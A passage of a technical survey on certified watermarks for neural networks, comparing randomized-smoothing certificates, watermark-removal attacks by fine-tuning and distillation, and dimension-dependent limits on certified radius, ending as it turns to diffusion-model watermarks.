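Each entry is a percentile, so the middle row also describes the noisy copies. A radius of 0.8 corresponds to the 21st percentile and a radius of 1.2 to about the 12th. Nearly four in five copies therefore kept at least 93% of the trigger labels, while about one in nine lost almost all of them. These failures limited the radius, which could have reached about 3.2σ at 99.9% confidence if all 10,000 copies had been perfect. Drawing more copies would hardly have helped.

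Training with more noise helped, but it reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 89.3% with an ordinary watermark, 86.0% with σ = 1 and 84.2% with σ = 1.2. At σ = 1.5, training failed under the same settings, though Bansal and colleagues found other settings that worked. The drop was smaller on MNIST, at 0.1 percentage points, and on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes, at about 1 point.

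### What happened under attack

Bansal and colleagues then attacked the watermark by fine-tuning and by distillation. In distillation, the attacker trains the stolen network further on unlabelled images, using the original network's outputs as labels. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the smoothed trigger accuracy was still 100%. At the higher of the two learning rates, the weights had moved a distance of about 46 after ten epochs, so the smoothed watermark survived far outside its certified radius.

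The plain watermark did much worse in the same fine-tuning test. Its trigger accuracy fell to 11%, slightly below the 14% for a watermark trained without noise. Noise training did help against distillation with one hard label per image, which left the plain watermark with 81% trigger accuracy, compared with 30% for the one trained without noise. Some attacks also defeated the smoothed check. Fast fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 reduced every version of the watermark to zero. Distillation with a penalty on the weights reduced the smoothed trigger accuracy to zero on all three datasets, although the plain check still found 27% on CIFAR-10. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have pushed the weights further from where they started.

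They also ran eleven attacks from a public toolkit for an hour each, about as long as it takes to train a new network. They counted a watermark as removed if its trigger accuracy fell below 30% while test accuracy stayed above 82%. Three attacks reduced the smoothed trigger accuracy to zero, two of them in about half a minute. Two others brought the plain trigger accuracy below 30%. No attack removed the watermark by both measures, which is a reason for an owner to check both. However, the experiment tested each attack alone, and an attacker could use more than one.

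In *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with stronger fine-tuning, noting that Bansal and colleagues had used only small learning rates. They checked the plain model. For the three kinds of trigger image, 27%, 0.1% and 9.5% of the noise-trained watermark remained, compared with 57%, 28% and 19% of an ordinary watermark, so noise training made the watermark less robust in this test.

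This doesn't contradict the certificate, since Gan and colleagues neither smoothed the model nor stayed within the radius. But it weakens the claim that noise training is worthwhile even for owners who never use the certificate. Their method trained the network against the most damaging nearby weight change that a single gradient step could find, rather than against random noise. It kept 97%, 67% and 96% under the same fine-tuning, though without a proof.

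### The case for a limit on distance

A real thief wants a network that still classifies well and no longer shows the watermark, regardless of how far the weights move. Bansal and colleagues concede that restricting the attacker to an ℓ2 ball is "not a completely realistic threat model", but defend it as a first step.

Ideally, a certificate would cover every modified network that remains about as accurate as the original, but nobody can describe that set in a form that a proof could use. A small ball around the original weights can stand in for part of it, provided that every network in the ball is still a good classifier. To find out how large the ball can be, Bansal and colleagues searched on CIFAR-10 for the weight changes that reduced test accuracy most. The worst change of length 0.6 left accuracy at 80.5%, the worst of length 1 left it at 67.1%, and the worst of length 1.8 left it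 at 8.4%, which is no better than guessing. If 80% counts as good, a thief might want any network within 0.6 of the original, so a watermark that fails within that distance also fails against real thieves.

They also argue that the distance the weights move tracks an attacker's effort. If no gradient is longer than L and the learning rate is r, each ordinary gradient step moves the weights by at most rL, so leaving a ball of radius ε takes at least ε/(rL) steps. In their experiments, training with a higher learning rate or with true labels, which people consider stronger attacks, generally moved the weights further.

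An attacker can exceed the certified distances with little fine-tuning. In the first epoch of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the weights moved 2.9 at the lower learning rate and 19.9 at the higher one. Bansal and colleagues estimate that an attacker leaves the certified region after 0.03 to 0.3 of an epoch, but it may take even less. They attacked with Adam, a training method whose first step changes almost every weight by about the learning rate. For 11 million weights and a learning rate of 0.001, that step has length 0.001 × √11,000,000, or about 3.3, so a single step could leave every ball in the table above.

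Their upper limit is also mistaken. They call it meaningless to defend a radius beyond 1.8, because a network at that distance may be no better than a random one. But this describes the worst direction, and a thief will choose a better one. Fine-tuned networks ten times further away still classify well, so a certificate that included them would be valuable to an owner. It might be harder to obtain, because the larger ball also contains ruined networks in which the watermark would have to survive, but it would cover many more of the thefts that matter.

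Gan and colleagues agree that the better threat model is an attacker who only has to preserve accuracy, and they call defence within a limited distance "only a prerequisite" for defence against such an attacker.

### Voting on each trigger image

*IPCert* (Jiang, Fang and Gong, 2023) combines the noisy copies differently. The verifier takes a vote among the copies on the label of each trigger image, instead of computing each copy's trigger accuracy and taking the median. The matching rate is the share of trigger images on which the winning label is the planted one.

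Cohen and colleagues' formula for image classifiers gives each vote a certified radius. The certified matching rate at radius R is the share of trigger images with the correct winning label and a certified radius above R. If 90 of 100 images meet both conditions at R = 1, no weight change of length 1 or less can lower the smoothed matching rate below 0.9.

For watermarks, Jiang and colleagues also add Gaussian noise to the weights during training. After each ordinary epoch, they average the trigger loss over several noisy copies and update the weights to reduce this average. A network trained this way had a much higher certified matching rate than one trained without noise.

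With 100 trigger images, σ = 1 and 10,000 noisy copies, the vote certified every planted label on CIFAR-10 up to a radius of 1.25. Median smoothing began to lose a large share of them beyond 0.75. But the stated confidence of 99.9% applies to one trigger image at a time. If each of 100 radii has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the confidence that all of them are right could be as low as 90%. Testing each image at a higher confidence level would fix this and reduce the radii only slightly.

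Majority voting is not always more robust than taking the median, although Jiang and colleagues call it intrinsically so. Suppose every noisy copy gets a different 80 of the 100 trigger images right, and the correct label for each image receives 80% of the votes. All copies then have a trigger accuracy of 80%, and median smoothing guarantees 80% up to the largest radius that the number of samples can certify. With voting, if the errors on each image all go to one other label, every image has a radius of 0.84σ. The certified matching rate is therefore 100% below that radius and zero above it. An owner who needs only a modest matching rate to prove theft would prefer the median in this case. Voting does better when a few copies fail badly but the correct label still wins easily on each image. It improves further when the wrong answers are spread over many labels, because the runner-up then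 gets few votes.

The required matching rate depends on the rates that innocent models reach. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 networks independently on CIFAR-10 and applied both smoothed checks to them. The highest matching rate was 0.15 with voting and 0.16 with the median. These measurements replace an assumption that Bansal and colleagues had made, at least for these trigger images and this kind of network.

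*IPCert* also certifies fingerprints, which identify a network without any special training. The owner searches for inputs near the finished network's decision boundaries, where a different network would probably answer differently. The network has not been trained to tolerate noise, so Jiang and colleagues had to reduce σ from 1 to 0.01. At that σ, sampling 10,000 copies limits the certified radius to about 0.03. Fine-tuning moved the fingerprinted CIFAR-10 network's parameters by 16.7, more than 500 times that radius.

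### Distance and direction

In *IPCert*, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with an ordinary watermark for 50 epochs. Afterwards, the weights had moved by 15.76 and test accuracy was 92%, but the matching rate, which the verifier checks without noise for ordinary watermarks, was still 0.61. The unrelated networks they tested never scored above 0.15, so the owner would have recognised the copy easily.

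They then assumed that an attacker knew the trigger images, perhaps from an insider, and searched for a parameter change that would remove the watermark while preserving accuracy. A change of length 2, about an eighth of the distance that fine-tuning had covered, brought the matching rate almost to zero and kept the test accuracy.

The difference lies in the direction of the change. For a small change δ, the trigger loss rises by about ∇L_trigger · δ, which is the length of the gradient times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. There is no particular reason for fine-tuning on ordinary pictures to follow the trigger gradient. If the cosine were 0.1, a change of length 15.8 would raise the loss about as much as a change of length 1.6 along the gradient. The approximation is crude over such distances, but it shows how a short change can destroy the watermark when a much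 longer one does little damage.

Gan and colleagues independently found the same pattern. They measured distance as a fraction of the length of the whole weight vector. Forty steps of fine-tuning moved their network by 0.14 and removed most of the watermark, while a change along the trigger gradient removed nearly all of it within a distance of 0.03.

All distances below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The first three rows are guarantees for every change up to that length, and the other rows are results of particular attacks.

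| Weight change | ℓ2 length | Noise in the check? | Watermark remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change, median with σ = 1 (Bansal and colleagues) | 1.0 | Yes | At least 51% |
| Any change, median with σ = 1.2 (Bansal and colleagues) | 1.0 | Yes | At least 98% |
| Any change, vote with σ = 1 (Jiang and colleagues) | 1.25 | Yes | 100% |
| Change chosen to remove the watermark (Jiang and colleagues) | 2 | No | Almost none |
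| Distillation, 50 epochs (Jiang and colleagues) | 15.1 | No | 80% |
| Fine-tuning, 50 epochs (Jiang and colleagues) | 15.8 | No | 61% |

Distance alone therefore does not measure how dangerous an attack is. Bansal and colleagues showed that a parameter change at a distance of about 2 can ruin the classifier. A different change at about the same distance can remove the watermark and leave the classifier intact. Fine-tuning moved the parameters eight times as far without ruining the classifier or removing the watermark.

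Surviving ordinary fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence about the worst case. The watermark survived an ordinary fine-tuning change of length 15 (last row), but a different change of length 2 was enough to remove it. Tests with ordinary fine-tuning still help predict what a careless thief or an innocent customer will do to a watermark.

The certificate covers parameter changes in every direction up to a distance of 1.25, but almost all real fine-tuning runs end far beyond that, where it gives no guarantee. The table can't show how close the certificate comes to the true limit, because the change of length 2 defeated a network that was trained and checked without noise. Finding the limit would require an equally thorough search for changes that defeat the noise-trained network under its smoothed check.

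Even these short radii depend on measuring the change in the ℓ2 norm. In *Dimension-independent Certified Neural Network Watermarks via Mollifier Smoothing*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argued that Bansal and colleagues' method gives no meaningful certificate for ℓp norms with p above 2 when a network has many weights. Diffusion models have far more weights than ResNet-18, and Qi and colleagues add that training them under noise in the same way would require a prohibitive amount of compute.

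## How the certified radius depends on the number of parameters

The Gaussian ℓ2 bound does not contain the number of parameters, d. If their noisy copies pass the test equally often, a network with a thousand weights and one with 860 million get the same certified radius from the same σ. But the noise vector gets longer as d grows, because its squared length is a sum of d terms that average σ² each, which makes its length about σ√d. A larger network therefore has to tolerate a longer noise vector to reach the same radius. The radius shrinks if the owner needs a guarantee in an ℓp norm with p above 2, such as a limit on the change to each weight.

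### Long noise, short radius

The UNet of the first Stable Diffusion has d = 860 million parameters. Adding noise with σ = 0.01 to every weight gives a noise vector of length 0.01 × √860,000,000, or about 293. The standard deviation of this length across draws is about σ/√2, or 0.007, so nearly every noisy copy lies at a distance between 293.2 and 293.3 from the original model.

The certified radius is at most 0.038, or 3.81σ. This is the sampling limit at 99.9% confidence when the score must stay above one half and all 100,000 sampled copies score perfectly. The tester examines models at a distance of 293, which is about 7,700 times this limit.

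Suppose the watermark disappears beyond a flat boundary in weight space, 0.037 away from the original model. A noisy copy crosses the boundary only if its noise has a component of more than 0.037 perpendicular to it. That component has a standard deviation of 0.01, so this happens about once in 10,000 draws, and noise in the other directions makes no difference. Finding that 99.99% of noisy copies keep the watermark therefore can't rule out such a boundary, and an attacker who knows where it is has to move the weights only 0.037 to cross it.

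Even converting the weights to a different number format can change them by more than this radius. Converting a weight near 0.02 from 32-bit to 16-bit floating point shifts it by at most 0.0000076. If all 860 million weights were near 0.02, the combined change would have length 0.13, more than three times the certified radius. People routinely run Stable Diffusion in 16-bit format without a visible loss of quality.

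The classifier experiments have the same gap between noise and radius. Bansal and colleagues used σ = 1 on about 11 million weights, so their noise had a length of about 3,300, while the certified radii were near 1. This helps explain how the smoothed watermark survived fine-tuning that moved the weights by 46. Training had already made the watermark robust to random changes about seventy times that large, and fine-tuning on ordinary pictures apparently did not move the weights in one of the rare directions where a small change removes the watermark.

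### Why a different noise distribution does not help

Perhaps another noise distribution would give a better ratio of radius to length. Let the noise η come from any distribution D, and let D + δ be the same distribution shifted by δ. The smoothed score is still S(θ) = E[s(θ + η)], and for every score between 0 and 1

|S(θ + δ) − S(θ)| ≤ TV(D, D + δ)

The score that equals 1 wherever the original density is higher than the shifted one, and 0 elsewhere, always reaches this limit. So a limit on the change that holds for every possible score can be small only if the shift barely changes the noise distribution. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved the matching statement for votes in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. If a noise distribution D protects the winning label of every classifier whenever that label leads by more than γ, then TV(D,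 D + δ) is at most γ for every allowed shift δ.

The total variation distance is easy to calculate when the density depends only on the distance from the centre and never rises with it. Draw the plane halfway between θ and θ + δ. Points on one side are closer to the old centre and points on the other side are closer to the new one, so the best guess about which distribution a point came from is to check its side. Let u be the component of the noise in the direction of δ. Then

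TV(D, D + δ) = P( |u| ≤ ‖δ‖₂/2 )

The number of weights, d, affects the certified radius through u. Noise of typical length L spreads its squared length evenly over d perpendicular directions, so u has a standard deviation of L/√d. Once ‖δ‖₂ is a few times L/√d, the two distributions hardly overlap.

For noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius ρ, u is nearly Gaussian in high dimensions, with standard deviation ρ/√d. For a small shift this gives

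TV ≈ (‖δ‖₂/ρ) · √(d/2π)

The dependence on d can also be derived geometrically. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) points out that, under uniform noise on a set, shifting the set by δ can raise an event's probability by at most the fraction of the shifted set that lies outside the original. For a ball, this part is a thin crescent whose volume is about ‖δ‖₂ times the volume of the ball's projection along δ, which is a ball with one dimension fewer. Dividing the projection's volume by that of the full ball gives the factor √(d/2π)/ρ when d is large.

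For small shifts, the total variation distance between a Gaussian and its shifted copy is ‖δ‖₂/(σ√(2π)). Replacing σ with L/√d gives the formula for a uniform ball of radius L. A uniform ball of radius 293 in 860 million dimensions therefore behaves much like Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01. Two such balls whose centres are only 0.04 apart share less than 5% of their volume.

One disadvantage of the ball is that its certified radius has a limit. Even if every noisy copy passes, the score can fall to one half after a shift of 1.35ρ/√d, and testing more copies cannot raise this limit. The Gaussian radius keeps growing slowly as more copies are tested, if all of them pass, because Gaussian noise has no edge and occasionally samples points beyond any boundary. Yang and colleagues tested uniform balls and other spherical distributions against ℓ2 changes to CIFAR-10 images, and found that they did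 about as well as the Gaussian but no better.

### How much noise a larger network tolerates

If σ can stay the same as the number of parameters d grows, the certified ℓ2 radius can too. If the ℓ2 norm of the noise has to stay the same instead, σ and the radius both fall as 1/√d.

A rough calculation for a single layer gives a result between these. Suppose a layer has n inputs and n outputs, and its weights are around 1/√n in size, which keeps the outputs on the same scale as the inputs. Noise of standard deviation σ on the weights changes each output by about σ√n. To keep this error at a fixed fraction of the output, σ has to fall as 1/√n. The layer has d = n² weights, so σ and the radius both fall as d^(−1/4), and a hundred times as many weights would reduce the radius by a factor of about three. The length of the weight vector is about √n, so as a fraction of that length the radius falls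 as d^(−1/2), or by a factor of ten for the same increase in weights.

Adding layers is worse for the certified radius. If each of k layers adds an independent error of the same relative size, the total error grows as √k, so the noise scale σ has to fall as 1/√k to keep the total error constant. If the layers have constant width, the number of parameters d is proportional to k, so the radius falls as 1/√d.

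These estimates leave out normalisation layers, the shortcut connections in a UNet, and any training for noise tolerance. They also leave out the sampler, which uses the same noisy weights at every denoising step, so errors at different steps are correlated and may not average out. One way to test the estimates would be to train the same watermark into diffusion models of several sizes and find the largest σ at which the watermark still works.

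Results for images are more encouraging, but they don't transfer well to weights. Yang and colleagues certified image classifiers against changes with a limited ℓ1 norm. At a radius of 2, they certified 43% of CIFAR-10 images and 42% of ImageNet images, although an ImageNet image contains about fifty times as many numbers. A large photograph tolerates more noise per pixel than a thumbnail because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. Weights aren't arranged so that neighbours repeat each other. A wide network may contain many neurons that do similar work, but the single-layer calculation already accounts for errors averaging out over n inputs.

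### Converting the radius to other norms

An ℓ2 certificate also covers changes measured in other norms. For p above 2, the ℓ2 norm is at most d^(1/2 − 1/p) times the ℓp norm, so an ℓ2 radius r₂ gives the ℓp radius

r_p = r₂ · d^(1/p − 1/2)

For the ℓ∞ norm, this is r₂/√d. The table uses σ = 0.01 and the largest ℓ2 radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify.

| Number of weights | Noise length | ℓ2 radius | ℓ4 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
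|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million | 33 | 0.038 | 0.00066 | 0.0000115 |
| 860 million | 293 | 0.038 | 0.00022 | 0.0000013 |
| 10 billion | 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.00012 | 0.00000038 |

For p between 1 and 2, the ℓp norm is never smaller than the ℓ2 norm, so the certified radius is at least 0.038 regardless of the number of weights. The argument over dimension therefore concerns only p above 2.

With Gaussian noise, the conversion from an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius is tight. A guarantee against all changes with ℓ∞ norm r must cover a change that moves every weight by exactly r. That change has ℓ2 norm r√d, and the Gaussian bound is exact for the worst score in that direction.

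Many common changes shift nearly every weight by a small amount. Rounding does this, and so does Adam's first step, which shifts each weight by about the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.000005 and 860 million weights, that step exceeds the ℓ∞ radius and has an ℓ2 length of about 0.15. An owner might prefer an ℓ∞ guarantee because its condition is easy to understand, such as "no weight moved by more than 0.001". Getting that guarantee from the ℓ2 certificate for Stable Diffusion would require an ℓ2 radius of 29.

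The conversion is much less of a problem for small images. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing each by 2/255 gives a total change with an ℓ2 length of 0.435. Gaussian smoothing can certify a radius of this size, and Blum and colleagues used it in their experiments. The same change to each of 860 million weights would have an ℓ2 length of 230.

### Lower bounds for every noise distribution

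Gaussian noise treats all directions alike, whereas an ℓ∞ ball is a cube whose corners are much further from its center than its faces are, so noise shaped to suit the cube might do better. Cohen and colleagues suggested in 2019 that other kinds of noise could give similar guarantees for other norms, but in 2020 three groups proved results against this for ℓp norms with p above 2.

Blum and colleagues showed how large the noise has to be. Suppose a distribution satisfies TV(D, D + δ) ≤ γ for every δ with ℓp norm up to ε, where p is at least 2. Then its mean squared length satisfies

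E‖η‖₂² ≥ (ε² · d^(2 − 2/p) / 800) · (1 − γ)/γ²

The proof starts with one-dimensional noise. If shifting the distribution by ε changes the probability of any event by at most γ, no interval of width ε can contain more than γ of the probability. This follows from dividing the line into intervals of width ε. The shift moves each interval's probability to its neighbour, and adding up these moves shows that no two intervals can differ by more than γ. Intervals far enough out contain arbitrarily little probability, so none can contain more than γ. The noise therefore has to spread over many intervals, which puts a lower bound on its typical size.

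The second step finds many directions in which this applies. For the ℓ∞ norm, Blum and colleagues use the corners of a cube, which are the vectors whose entries are all ε or −ε. Their ℓ∞ norm is only ε, but their ℓ2 length is ε√d. If some entries are allowed to be zero, at least d/2 such vectors can be perpendicular to one another. The noise must have a large component in each of these directions, and by Pythagoras's theorem its squared length is at least the sum of the squares of these components.

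If an owner wants to allow a change of 0.001 to each of 860 million weights, with γ = 1/2, the bound requires noise with a root mean square of at least 1.5 per weight. Gaussian noise would need 22. This difference of a factor of about fifteen does not depend on d, and Blum and colleagues did not try to find the best constant. They conclude that certifying an ℓ2 radius with Gaussian noise and dividing it by √d is almost the best that smoothing can do for the ℓ∞ norm.

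The bound holds even if the noise is not smooth, symmetric or independent across weights. It also applies to distributions that put nearly all of their noise on a few weights, because for p above 2 at least 99% of the components must have a variance that grows with d. If the noise is independent and identically distributed across the weights, it must also be heavy-tailed, meaning it occasionally produces very large values.

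Yang and colleagues object that a bound on the size of the noise is only indirect evidence. Large noise is a problem only if it ruins the classifier, and Blum and colleagues' theorem does not address this. Their own theorem considers robustness and usefulness together. It requires a smoothing scheme to satisfy two conditions:

1. If a yes-or-no classifier answers "yes" with probability at least 1/2 + s under the noise at one point, it still answers "yes" with probability at least 1/2 at every point within ε.
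2. For any two points at least 1 apart, some classifier can tell their noisy versions apart, with probabilities that differ by at least ℓ.

The second condition is weak. It asks only that the noise leave some difference between distant points, and the classifier that finds the difference can be anything at all. Without such a condition, a tester could use enormous noise, so that every point gave nearly the same answer and the radius was huge but useless. Yang and colleagues proved that if s is small enough compared with ℓ, then

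ε ≤ K · min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2))

where K does not depend on d. Gaussian noise reaches this rate for every p. The theorem also covers schemes that use a different noise distribution at every point, which Blum and colleagues' does not.

The reason is again that small differences in many directions add up. Changing any one coordinate by 1 has to leave a detectable difference. Under the ℓ∞ norm, changing all d coordinates by 1 is still a move of only distance 1. Yang and colleagues use cotype, a property of normed spaces, to show that the separate differences combine to at least about √d times a typical one. Since a total variation distance can't exceed 1, the smoothed answers must already change substantially over a distance of about 1/√d.

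Yang and colleagues report that Kumar and colleagues concurrently showed that certain classes of noise distribution cannot certify robustness in the ℓ∞ norm without losing a factor that depends on the dimension. Yang and colleagues' theorem is more general because it does not restrict the noise to particular classes.

### What carries over from images to weights

These theorems are about lists of d numbers, and their proofs also hold when the numbers are weights. But the conclusion that smoothing fails for images also relies on facts about images.

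Blum and colleagues argue that the required noise eventually overwhelms an image because pixel brightness runs only from 0 to 255. Weights have no fixed range, so noise of 1.5 per weight doesn't necessarily ruin a model. If a normalisation layer follows a group of weights, the owner can multiply them all by 100 without changing the model's output. The model then tolerates 100 times as much noise, and the certified radius becomes 100 times larger. But an attacker's changes must also be 100 times larger to have the same effect, so the larger radius gives no extra protection. Comparisons of radii between networks of different sizes should therefore at least state the lengths of the weight vectors.

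To apply Yang and colleagues' usefulness condition to weights, the owner has to choose a unit of distance, meaning how far apart two models must be before their noisy copies should differ. The condition then applies to every pair of models at that distance. A watermark test needs much less, because it only has to separate the watermarked model from unrelated ones, and the noise may hide every other difference. If a watermark depended on only m of the weights, a tester could add very heavy noise to the rest, and m would replace d in the bound. A tester can't do much of this in real networks, since heavy noise in one layer tends to scramble whatever passes through it.

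The lower bounds also assume that the score could be any function. A diffusion model's score is surely better behaved than the worst case, but a certificate that uses only the pass rate can't take this into account, so the bounds apply to it in full.

The main way around these limits is therefore to use more information. Yang and colleagues mention an algorithm by Dvijotham and colleagues that computes many statistics of the classifier under noise instead of one probability. It improves the radius but is 100 times slower. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also measures the pass rate under a second noise distribution. Suppose 99% of copies pass at noise level σ. If the true score had a flat boundary, which is the worst case for the Gaussian bound, only 88% would pass at 2σ. Measuring 95% at 2σ rules out that boundary, and the worst score that fits both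 measurements may give a longer radius.

Both methods were designed for image classifiers, but in principle they would also work for weights, since they treat the classifier as a black box. The extra measurements would take a lot of compute for a diffusion model. They would also have to be made at noise levels where the pass rate is informative. A tester would learn little at 2σ, for example, from a model that fails completely there.

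### Mollifier smoothing

Ren and colleagues claim in their abstract that their watermarking method has a "dimension-independent certified radius" for every ℓp norm from p = 1 to infinity when the network has many parameters. If the claim holds in the sense that a Stable Diffusion owner would need, it would be a large improvement over every radius in the table above.

A mollifier is a smooth bump function φ that is never negative, vanishes outside a bounded region and has a total integral of 1. A standard example is

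φ(z) = C · exp( −1/(1 − ‖z‖₂²) ) for ‖z‖₂ < 1, and 0 otherwise

where C makes the integral equal 1. The narrower or wider version φ_w(z) = w^(−d) · φ(z/w) vanishes outside a ball of radius w. Kurt Friedrichs introduced these functions in 1944 to replace functions that have jumps and corners with smooth ones close to them, so that the tools of calculus would apply. The replacement is the convolution

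(s ∗ φ_w)(θ) = ∫ s(θ − z) · φ_w(z) dz

This is a weighted average of the score over all models within w of θ. Since φ_w is never negative and integrates to 1, it is a probability density, so the convolution is the expected score under random noise with that density. *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing using Quasiconcave Optimization* (2023) likewise treats ordinary Gaussian smoothing as convolution with a Gaussian, which filters out rapid changes. Apart from how one computes the average, the main difference between a mollifier and a Gaussian is that the mollifier's noise has a maximum length.

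The smoothness of the mollifier therefore can't defeat the lower bounds, which hold for noise of any shape. If the noise never leaves an ℓ2 ball of radius w, its mean squared length is at most w². Putting this into Blum and colleagues' inequality with γ = 1/2 gives

ε ≤ 20 · w · d^(1/p − 1)

For 860 million weights, the certified ℓ2 radius is then at most 0.0007w and the ℓ∞ radius at most 0.00000002w. The standard bump's certified radii are well below these limits. In high dimensions nearly all of its volume lies close to the edge of the ball, so it behaves much like the uniform ball, whose certified ℓ2 radius is at most 1.35w/√d, or about 0.00005w.

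A larger γ relaxes the inequality, because the guarantee then needs to cover only nearly perfect scores. This changes the factor of 20 but not the power of d.

The certified radius could still be "dimension-independent", depending on what stays fixed as the network grows. The following table applies to Gaussian noise and spherical mollifiers.

| What stays fixed as d grows | Noise on each weight | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
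|---|---|---|---|
| Total noise length | Falls as 1/√d | Falls as 1/√d | Falls as 1/d |
| Noise on each weight | Fixed | Fixed | Falls as 1/√d |
| ℓ∞ radius | Grows as √d | Grows as √d | Fixed |

A mollifier keeps a fixed ℓ∞ radius as the number of parameters d grows if its width w grows in proportion to d, but so does a Gaussian if its σ grows as √d. Neither would be much use if the watermark did not survive the noise. To allow a change of 0.001 in each of 860 million weights, w must be at least 43,000 by Blum and colleagues' inequality, and about 640,000 for the uniform ball.

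The lower bounds concern methods that must work for all scores, so a proof could also avoid them by assuming that the plain score changes by at most K times the ℓp norm of any weight change. Every average of the score over noise then has the same property, so a smoothed score of S stays above τ for all weight changes with ℓp norm less than (S − τ)/K. This formula does not contain d and holds for every p and every mollifier.

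But the guarantee in such a proof comes entirely from the assumption about K, so it would also hold for the plain model without smoothing. K may itself depend on d. For the ℓ∞ norm, K must be at least the sum of the absolute values of the score's partial derivatives, and for a gradient of fixed ℓ2 length this sum can be as large as √d times that length. Nobody has an upper bound on K for a large diffusion model, and no such bound exists for a yes-or-no score.

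A third possibility is to bound each partial derivative of the smoothed score. Some mollifiers give a bound independent of d, such as a product of the same one-dimensional bump for every weight. This gives a dimension-independent ℓ1 radius, since the score changes by at most the largest partial derivative times the sum of the absolute changes in the weights. It does not give a dimension-independent ℓ∞ radius, because all d weights can move at once and their effects add up.

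In their abstract, Ren and colleagues do not state how the width of the mollifier depends on d, what they assume about the network, or how accurate the smoothed watermark is at the certified radii, and they give no experimental figures. These details determine whether the result actually escapes the lower bounds, achieves a fixed radius by increasing the noise, or holds only for a restricted class of scores. The lower bounds do rule out the strongest reading, in which the ℓ∞ radius does not shrink as d grows, the noise on each weight stays fixed, and the score may be any function. Qi and colleagues class the method among those for small classifiers and say that it cannot be transferred directly to text-to-image diffusion models.

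#### Replacing the samples with an equation

Ren and colleagues also use the theory of partial differential equations to approximate the smoothed score, in order to avoid both the thousands of noisy copies that randomized smoothing needs and the numerical integration that an exact mollifier would require. Grid integration is infeasible for a large network because even two grid points per weight would mean 2^d evaluations for d weights.

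The heat equation shows how a differential equation can take the place of random samples. Let S(θ, v) be the Gaussian-smoothed score with variance v = σ². It satisfies

∂S/∂v = ½ · ΔS

where ΔS is the sum of the second derivatives of S with respect to all d weights. At v = 0 there is no smoothing, and S is the plain score. Increasing the noise spreads high and low scores into their surroundings, just as heat spreads through a metal plate. For small noise, a single step of the equation gives S ≈ s + (σ²/2) · Δs, which needs derivatives at one model instead of scores from many.

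The correction in this approximation can grow with the number of weights d, because Δs is a sum of d second derivatives. The correction equals σ²d/2 times their average, and with σ = 0.01 and 860 million weights, σ²d/2 is 43,000. Unless the average second derivative is far below 1/43,000, the correction is too large for a score between 0 and 1, and later terms in the expansion also matter. The approximation also fails for a yes-or-no score, whose derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the formula just returns the unsmoothed score.

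Ren and colleagues' abstract doesn't give their equation, and they may use a better approximation than this one. But any approximation needs a proven limit on its error before it can support a certificate. Sampling has such a limit, a confidence level that holds for every score. If the error is unknown, the result is an estimate of robustness, which can help compare models but doesn't guarantee anything about an attack.

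### Smoothing fewer directions

An owner can also reduce d by adding noise to only some of the weights, or only in some directions. Choose m perpendicular directions in weight space, and let P be the d × m matrix whose columns are unit vectors in these directions. The noise is then

η = σ · P · g, where g ~ N(0, I_m)

Gaussian noise restricted to an m-dimensional subspace has length about σ√m, instead of σ√d for noise added to all d parameters. The Gaussian proof still holds for any δ in the subspace, so the ℓ2 radius for a given σ and pass rate is the same. The advantage is that the network may tolerate a larger σ.

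Suppose the model can tolerate noise of length 293, however it is distributed. If the noise is spread over 860 million directions, σ can be 0.01 and the certified radius is at most 0.038. With only 1 million directions, σ can be 0.29 and the radius is at most 1.1, about 29 times larger. The assumption may overstate this second radius, because a network may be much more sensitive to noise in a million important weights than to noise of the same length spread over all of them.

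The guarantee holds only if the fine-tuning change δ lies entirely within the subspace where noise is added. The noisy copies of the original model all lie in an affine subspace through θ. If δ has any component outside the noised subspace, however small, the noisy copies of the attacked model lie in a parallel affine subspace that does not intersect the first. The total variation distance between the two distributions is then 1, and the original model's pass rate gives no information about the attacked model. Adding a little noise in the remaining directions restores some protection, but the certified radius in those directions is proportional to the scale of that smaller noise.

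The directions have to include every change that the fine-tuning procedure can make, so choosing them at random doesn't work. Projecting a typical fine-tuning change onto a random subspace with 1 million of the 860 million dimensions keeps only about 3.4% of its length.

LoRA in its usual form does not confine the changes to a small subspace, even though it trains few parameters. For a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix W and rank 4, the two thin matrices B and A have only 8,000 entries between them. But the sum of two rank-4 changes can have rank 8, and adding enough rank-4 changes can produce any 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. The smallest subspace that contains all possible LoRA changes is therefore the whole million-dimensional space.

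A provider can fix this by choosing A in advance and training only B. The possible changes then form a subspace with 4,000 dimensions, and the noise in that layer has length 63σ instead of 1,000σ. If the rows of A are perpendicular and have length 1, the ℓ2 length of the change to W equals that of the change to B, so the provider can add noise to B and use the resulting radius for W without converting it.

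Another option is to treat B and A as the parameters and add noise to all 8,000 of their entries. The Gaussian proof applies to any list of numbers, so this gives a valid certificate for changes to B and A. The radius is then a distance in these entries, and it depends on how the provider scales them. Multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 leaves BA the same but changes how far each matrix must move to produce a given effect.

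Both options suit hosted fine-tuning, where the provider controls which parameters the customer's data can change. The provider can also easily limit the size of the change by measuring it and scaling it back if it exceeds the certified radius. With open weights, an attacker can unfreeze A or train the full matrix W, and the guarantee does not cover even a tiny change outside the chosen subspace.

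## The certified watermark for text-to-image diffusion models

A generator does not label its pictures, so the owner needs a separate classifier to read the watermark from them. Cert-LAS, the certified watermark by Qi and colleagues for Stable Diffusion v1.4, uses a second diffusion model as this classifier.

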